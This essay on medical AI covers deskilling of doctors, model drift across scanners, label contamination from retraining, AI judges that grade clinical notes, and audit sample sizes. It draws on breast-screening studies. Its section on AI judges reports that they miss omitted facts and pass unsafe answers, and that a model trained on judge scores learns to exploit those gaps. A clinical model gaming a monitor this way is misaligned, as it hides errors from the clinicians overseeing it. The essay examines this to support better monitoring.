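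Examinations without AI can reveal never-skilling, which good scores with a model would hide. Robert Wachter points out to AAMC that airline pilots already have to pass simulator tests every six months. The school experiments are good evidence that such tests are needed, since students' practice scores with AI predicted their exam results so poorly. Quinn recommends spoken and practical examinations, and X-ray tests with the AI disabled.

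An ordinary examination could still miss mis-skilling. Suppose 5% of the cases are of a kind that the hospital's own model tends to get wrong, and a resident who has absorbed its error gets a quarter of those wrong. She would lose only 1.25% of the marks. To detect the problem, examiners would have to include many more such cases, which they can do only if someone has recorded the model's errors.

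Examinations taken without the model also give hospitals a reason to leave residents some routine work. If residents must pass one to qualify, those at a hospital that lets the model do all their routine work will fail, and the hospital will struggle to attract new ones. A test in the third year of training would also show a problem within three years, while a count of specialists might not show it for ten years or more.

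## Who checks and improves the models when there are fewer experts

Examiners would need a record of a model's errors, which comes largely from specialists who disagree with the model about patients in their ordinary work. A country that trains fewer specialists, or trains them less well, will have fewer people who can tell when a model is wrong and help fix it.

### The work a model needs

| Work | Example | Does it need practising experts? |
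|---|---|---|
| Define the disease | Deciding where arthritis begins on a knee X-ray | Yes |
| Label cases | Marking tumours on old mammograms | Less so if a biopsy or later illness settles the case |
| Set the operating point | Choosing how many women to recall | Partly |
| Notice drift | Seeing recalls double after a clinic buys new machines | Not for extra recalls, but often for extra misses |
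| Investigate failures | Working out why the model missed a tumour | Yes |
| Recognise new diseases and artefacts | Telling a stray wire from a lung nodule | Yes |

A statistician can calculate how many cancers a model would miss and how many false alarms it would raise at each threshold for flagging a scan. Doctors and patients have to decide how many needless recalls they would accept to avoid one missed cancer, but they don't need to read scans every day to do that.

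When a model misses a tumour, someone who could have found it has to judge whether it was visible on the scan. Recognising new diseases also requires doctors who see patients. A chest X-ray model trained before 2020 had no category for COVID-19, so it could at best have labelled the disease as something else.

Some AI errors are obvious to a radiologist but hard for anyone else to spot. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described software that kept mistaking nipple shadows and heart-monitor leads for disease. They wanted a button for reporting such mistakes while reading images.

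### What went wrong in Aberdeen

The GEMINI study of breast screening found 11 extra cancers with a model's help, but its record of technical problems is just as useful here. De Vries and colleagues had several in about seven months. Two people read every mammogram throughout, so no woman missed a diagnosis because of them. We can therefore ask who would have noticed each problem if nobody had been reading the mammograms.

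The images of 4,992 women, or 29%, never reached the model because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. If the model had been the only reader and the system had treated missing results as normal, about 50 women with cancer would have received an all-clear, based on the centre's usual detection rate. But a clerk could have caught the fault on the first day by comparing the number of women X-rayed with the number of results.

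Another 1,260 examinations, about 10% of those the model received, fell outside its permitted use. The software identified and rejected these itself, but someone still had to read them, and would have to keep reading such examinations for as long as the software has these limits.

The company had advised recalibrating the model before the study began. The team could not do this within its time limits and rules, so it kept thresholds from older data. At the threshold in live use, the model flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the older data. A computer could have detected that rise, but judging whether the extra flags were cancers required senior readers, who dismissed nearly all of the cases they reviewed.

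The team also froze all changes to the X-ray machines and their software. At the same site, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) had found in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that the model's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the machines. Upgrades can wait for the length of a seven-month study, but a hospital has to install them eventually. If recalls tripled in a service with no human readers, staff at the assessment clinic would notice within days because their queue would grow.

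A fault that makes the model flag too few women doesn't create a queue. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine, first with the same threshold for all three makes and then with a separate threshold for each make.

| Machine | Women flagged, shared threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
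|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

The model missed 12 of the 35 cancers in the Philips row, although its low recall rate would have looked good to a manager. The researchers knew about all 12 because radiologists had found them at screening. Without those radiologists, the women would have received normal results, and the programme would have learned of the cancers only when they caused symptoms or turned up at a later screen.

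With only 35 cancers, the true sensitivity on the Philips machine could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. But a plausible cause of the loss is that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, according to an executive at the company. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost sensitivity, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some clinics may have to stop using the model on certain machines.

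### Drift after deployment

In London, Kelly and colleagues at Google had to reset the model's threshold after two weeks, before they had any cancer outcomes. They used recalls as a stand-in for those outcomes, aiming to keep the model's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's and arbitrations below two and a half times their usual number.

Human readers were therefore the standard of comparison. They were a good one because they had read the same women's images in the same weeks, and the mix of women varied a lot from week to week. A service without readers could compare the model's recall rate with its past rate, but it could not easily tell whether the model's performance or the mix of women had changed. Part of the drift in London came from new equipment. In the team's older data, the model recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3%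 of those X-rayed on an older one.

The settings on a scanner can matter as much as its make. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a lung nodule detector on 21 CT scans. The detector's sensitivity fell by about 4 percentage points at a lower radiation dose and by 19 points with slices 5 millimetres thick. A radiographer could change these settings for reasons unrelated to AI, and might not know that the hospital had a nodule detector.

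Models that predict what will happen to a patient also drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 on the next six years of records. The model performed worst between 2020 and 2022. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 when retrained every six months. Retraining every three months was no better. A researcher on a study of the US veterans' health system told HMP Global Learning Network that a score predicting hospital admission or death for more than five million veterans had also become less accurate over time.

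Retraining therefore helps, though not dramatically in the emergency example. It also needs fresh labels, which are influenced by the model itself once doctors have started using it.

### Errors that return as labels

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and a model flags 900 of them from their scans. Doctors who have seen the model's answers find 40 of the other 100. The hospital's records now show 940 patients with the disease and list the remaining 60 as healthy. If engineers train the next version on these records, it will learn from 60 diseased scans labelled healthy, all of which the first version missed. The hospital will also overestimate the current model's sensitivity, calculating 96% (900 out of 940) from its records when the true figure is 90%.

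If no doctor checks the cases the model clears, as with moles that DERM discharges unreviewed, all 100 missed cases are recorded as healthy.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this process with intensive care records. They trained a model to predict which patients would die within 48 hours and retrained it every year on the latest data. They assumed that every false alarm came true in the records, as could happen if doctors stopped treating a patient whom the model had wrongly classed as dying. The model got worse over the years, and did so faster if it started with more false alarms. Such a model can seem stable or even improved when it is tested against the corrupted records.

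This was a deliberate worst case in which nobody questioned the model. The researchers also tried letting only half of the errors, chosen at random, into the training data. The model then held up better than one with a stricter threshold that made half as many false alarms to begin with. So a reviewer who catches only half of a model's errors may still do a lot to protect the next version. However, real reviewers catch the easy errors rather than a random half, so the hard ones go into the training data.

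Before adopting a model, hospitals often run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that no doctor sees. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal problems that arise when predictions change the records, because unseen predictions can't change them.

A model's correct predictions can also corrupt the data used to retrain it. If it warns that a patient is about to collapse and doctors prevent the collapse, the record shows a warning but no collapse, which looks like a false alarm. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in which a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.

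The effect looks smaller at one hospital that tried to measure it, St Michael's in Toronto, which has used CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert had prevented a deterioration, then simulated retraining with rates in that range. The rate closest to the hospital's experience was about one alert in ten. Each retraining lowered the model's score on a standard measure of accuracy by less than 2%, although the losses added up. The loss was small partly because most alerts did not change what happened to the patient, so a model that prevented more deteriorations would lose more accuracy. Leaving patients who had an alert and then did not deteriorate out of the retraining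 data may help.

AI-written text is a newer source of contamination. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on real medical notes, then trained fresh copies on the first models' output, and repeated this for four generations. In chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sample reports no longer mentioned any mass, nodule or fracture. The models' rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%.

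This too is a worst case, because no hospital trains a model only on the output of its predecessor. Some of the models were also very small by current standards. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality largely preserved the variety. But someone has to know which records are real, and in most databases an AI-drafted note counts as human-written even if the doctor signed it without reading it.

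### Truth from biopsies, registries and outcomes

All of this matters less if a model can be checked against something other than a doctor's reading. In breast screening, the correct answer often comes from biopsies and cancer registries, which record every diagnosis in a region. The Swiss team linked its data to the regional registry and identified 15 women with an interval cancer within a year. For surgery, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an American risk calculator, built from the records of 1.4 million patients, whose predictions anyone can compare with recorded deaths and complications.

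This is the best reply to the worry about a shortage of experts, and I think it mostly succeeds for screening with registry follow-up. Even there, though, biopsies alone can't reveal missed cancers, because only recalled women have biopsies. Registries are also slow, which is why the GEMINI results came out without data on interval cancers. A company that updates its model every year will have replaced each version before anyone knows how many cancers it missed.

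The reply fails where experts define the disease. Doctors grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 from X-rays, and no biopsy settles whether a knee is a 1 or a 2. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two residents independently graded 50 knees from a public collection. Their agreement on the exact grade scored 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they were usually within one grade of each other. The researchers had left out images that the collection's own labels classed as indeterminate, but the three doctors ended up putting 23 of the 50 in that class.

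Companies would like to make labelling cheaper by having people without medical training do it with AI's help, so that they need fewer doctors. The experiment tested this with fifty-one Hungarian high-school students, who labelled the knees with and without a model. Measured against the collection's labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model. Measured against the panel's labels, on the 27 knees the panel considered clear, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. Whether AI had helped the students depended on whose labels counted as true, and without experts nobody could have raised that question. The panel had only three readers, two of them still in training, and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that it was better than the original graders.

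A health service might avoid this problem by predicting something it can count instead of the grade, such as who has a knee replacement within ten years. That would probably be more useful to patients too. But the decision to operate depends on surgeons, waiting lists and perhaps the model's own prediction.

Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can be dangerous. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* works through the case of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model puts the chance of survival at 9%. The hospital requires a chance above 10% before it offers a machine that oxygenates the blood, so the patient goes without it and dies. The death counts as a correct prediction and becomes data for the next round of training. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the general point that a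 model can stay accurate after deployment and still harm patients, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would miss the harm.

### Models that check models

Other models could do some of the checking, and fatigue doesn't affect them. Rules and simple programs are already enough for some of it, such as confirming that every scan has a result. Two image classifiers from different companies could read the same mammograms, and a radiologist could look only at the cases where they disagree. As with two human readers, this would not catch anything that both missed.

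Developers increasingly use one language model, called an AI judge, to grade another's written work. Clinicians can't check all this text themselves, since one company's software alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Abou Mrad and colleagues review how well these judges perform.

Automated judges are good at spotting false additions to a note but poor at spotting omissions. When researchers deleted one fact from a note, judges of eight different designs were barely better than chance at telling it from the complete version. For example, if a patient with chest pain is told to go to the emergency department if it returns, a judge may well pass a note that omits this advice. Designing the judge to check each fact in the conversation against the note partly restored its performance.

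In a test of advice software for pediatricians, judges that gave only a pass or fail verdict approved 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so a panel of them could agree and still be wrong. A high overall agreement rate can hide this problem. If physicians rate 5 of 100 answers unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with them 95% of the time but catches none of the unsafe answers.

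Human experts are also an imperfect standard. When three urologists reviewed the errors that an AI auditor had flagged in 124 consultations, their agreement on which ones mattered was only slight to fair. AI judges will probably improve, as the models they grade have, but confirming this still requires comparing them with doctors who have not seen their verdicts. Of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human expert check the judges, and the rest had a median of three experts.

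The risk grows if developers use the judge's scores to train the model, because the model then learns to produce whatever scores well, including errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent clinicians to test every such change on cases not used in development. One of them co-founded a company that builds tools for holding clinical AI accountable, so he has an interest in more checking, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

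### How many cases an audit needs

Disease is rare in screening, so even a large fall in sensitivity takes a long time to detect. Suppose a service knows that its sensitivity has been 80% and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall. About 109 women in every 10,000 have a cancer at the screen or before the next one, as in the English figures at the start.

| Fall in sensitivity | People with the disease needed | People screened, at 109 per 10,000 | People screened, at 10 per 10,000 |
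|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 12,600 | 137,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 528 | 48,400 | 528,000 |

A service the size of Aberdeen's, which screens about 29,000 women a year, would need five months of screening to detect the larger fall and 20 months to detect the smaller one. It would then have to wait up to three years for the last interval cancers to appear.

Checking that a model works equally well for different groups of women takes longer still. Kelly and colleagues estimate they would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the detection rate in their own data it would take at least 20,000. Their study of 115,973 women included 1,132 of mixed ethnicity, 21 of whom had cancer.

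A quicker method is for radiologists to read a random sample of the cases the model has cleared. The sample has to be random because selecting the cases the model is least certain about will leave out its high-confidence errors. In Germany, radiologists found about 1.7 cancers in every 10,000 mammograms that the software had labelled normal. If the usual rate were 2 per 10,000 and a fault raised it to 20, radiologists would need to read roughly 2,000 cleared cases to have a good chance of noticing. If the fault only doubled the rate to 4, they would need to read roughly 50,000.

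If a model cleared 64% of women, as the rule in Córdoba would, and radiologists read the scans of 5% of those women, they would read about 900 a year in Aberdeen. At that rate, they would need more than two years to notice the serious fault and over 50 to notice the mild one. Across England, they would read about 68,000 a year and could notice the mild fault in nine months. So this kind of audit makes sense for a country but hardly for a single hospital, unless the fault is local. A fault caused by a machine upgrade in one town, for example, would barely change the national figure.

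The service can keep a running total of how far each month's results depart from what it expected and investigate when the total crosses a limit. This can be faster than waiting for a fixed sample. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose tracking disagreements between clinicians and AI judges this way.

### Would a small corps of specialists be enough?

Perhaps a country needs only a few experts to look after its models, just as a few engineers look after the standards for weights and measures. The figures for breast screening in England seem to support this. If about 10% of the 2.15 million examinations a year fell outside the model's permitted use, as in Aberdeen, two people would still read each of those, giving about 447,000 readings. The 5% audit would bring the total to about 515,000, enough for about 100 readers to do the required 5,000 each a year, compared with at most 860 readers today.

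These readers could even cope if England had to withdraw the model for a month. Each would face about 3,500 readings. De Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds per reading, so that is nearly 60 hours on top of their other work, which would be unpleasant but possible. Other radiologists would still see recalled women in the assessment clinics and take biopsies, so the country would not lose its knowledge of what cancer looks like.

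A national corps works less well for rare diseases, where it might have three members, two of them close to retirement. It also depends on a central programme with uniform records. A general hospital may run many models from different companies, each with its own threshold and its own failures on the hospital's scanners, and the corps can't visit every time someone changes a setting.

A smaller profession would also have to plan how to replace its members. If England had 100 readers and 4% retired each year, it would need four new ones annually, and closing a single training centre could interrupt the supply. The shortage might go unnoticed for years, because auditors have little to report while a model is working well.

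In *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026), the radiologist Khan Siddiqui argues that practices can now adapt ready-made models using a small set of their own cases. The article is tagged with the name of HOPPR, a company in this business, and reports no test of the results. If he is right, each practice would need radiologists who can choose and label those cases well, so local experts would have more work.

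### What hospitals and regulators do now

Monitoring is patchy. In 2024, 71% of American general hospitals outside the federal system used predictive AI, according to figures cited by He and colleagues. In a 2023 survey by Nong and colleagues, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. A hospital could answer yes after a single test at installation, so these figures don't show how many hospitals keep checking their models.

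*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes current monitoring as ad hoc and reactive, and identifies the scarcity of reliable labels as a main obstacle.

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* follows one product, Celsus, through several versions. Its monitors counted technical defects, radiologists scored its findings on real cases, and the product was tested for calibration as new versions came out. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, recommends that programmes continuously track recalls, the share of recalled women who have cancer, and interval cancers, and recalibrate periodically.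 Breast screening programmes already collect most of these data. In the last phase of Utah's prescription pilot, doctors check only a sample of renewals, which is a form of auditing cleared cases.

The FDA now lets a company set out in advance how it will change a model and test each change, so it doesn't have to apply again for every update. In its guidance, the agency asks for a justified reference standard and for test data kept separate from development, but it sets no accuracy threshold for AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, described by Abou Mrad and colleagues, the agency asks how to evaluate an AI system that supervises another. Hospitals can already ask a supplier which scanners its model has been tested on, who labelled the test cases, and whether those people had seen the model's output first.
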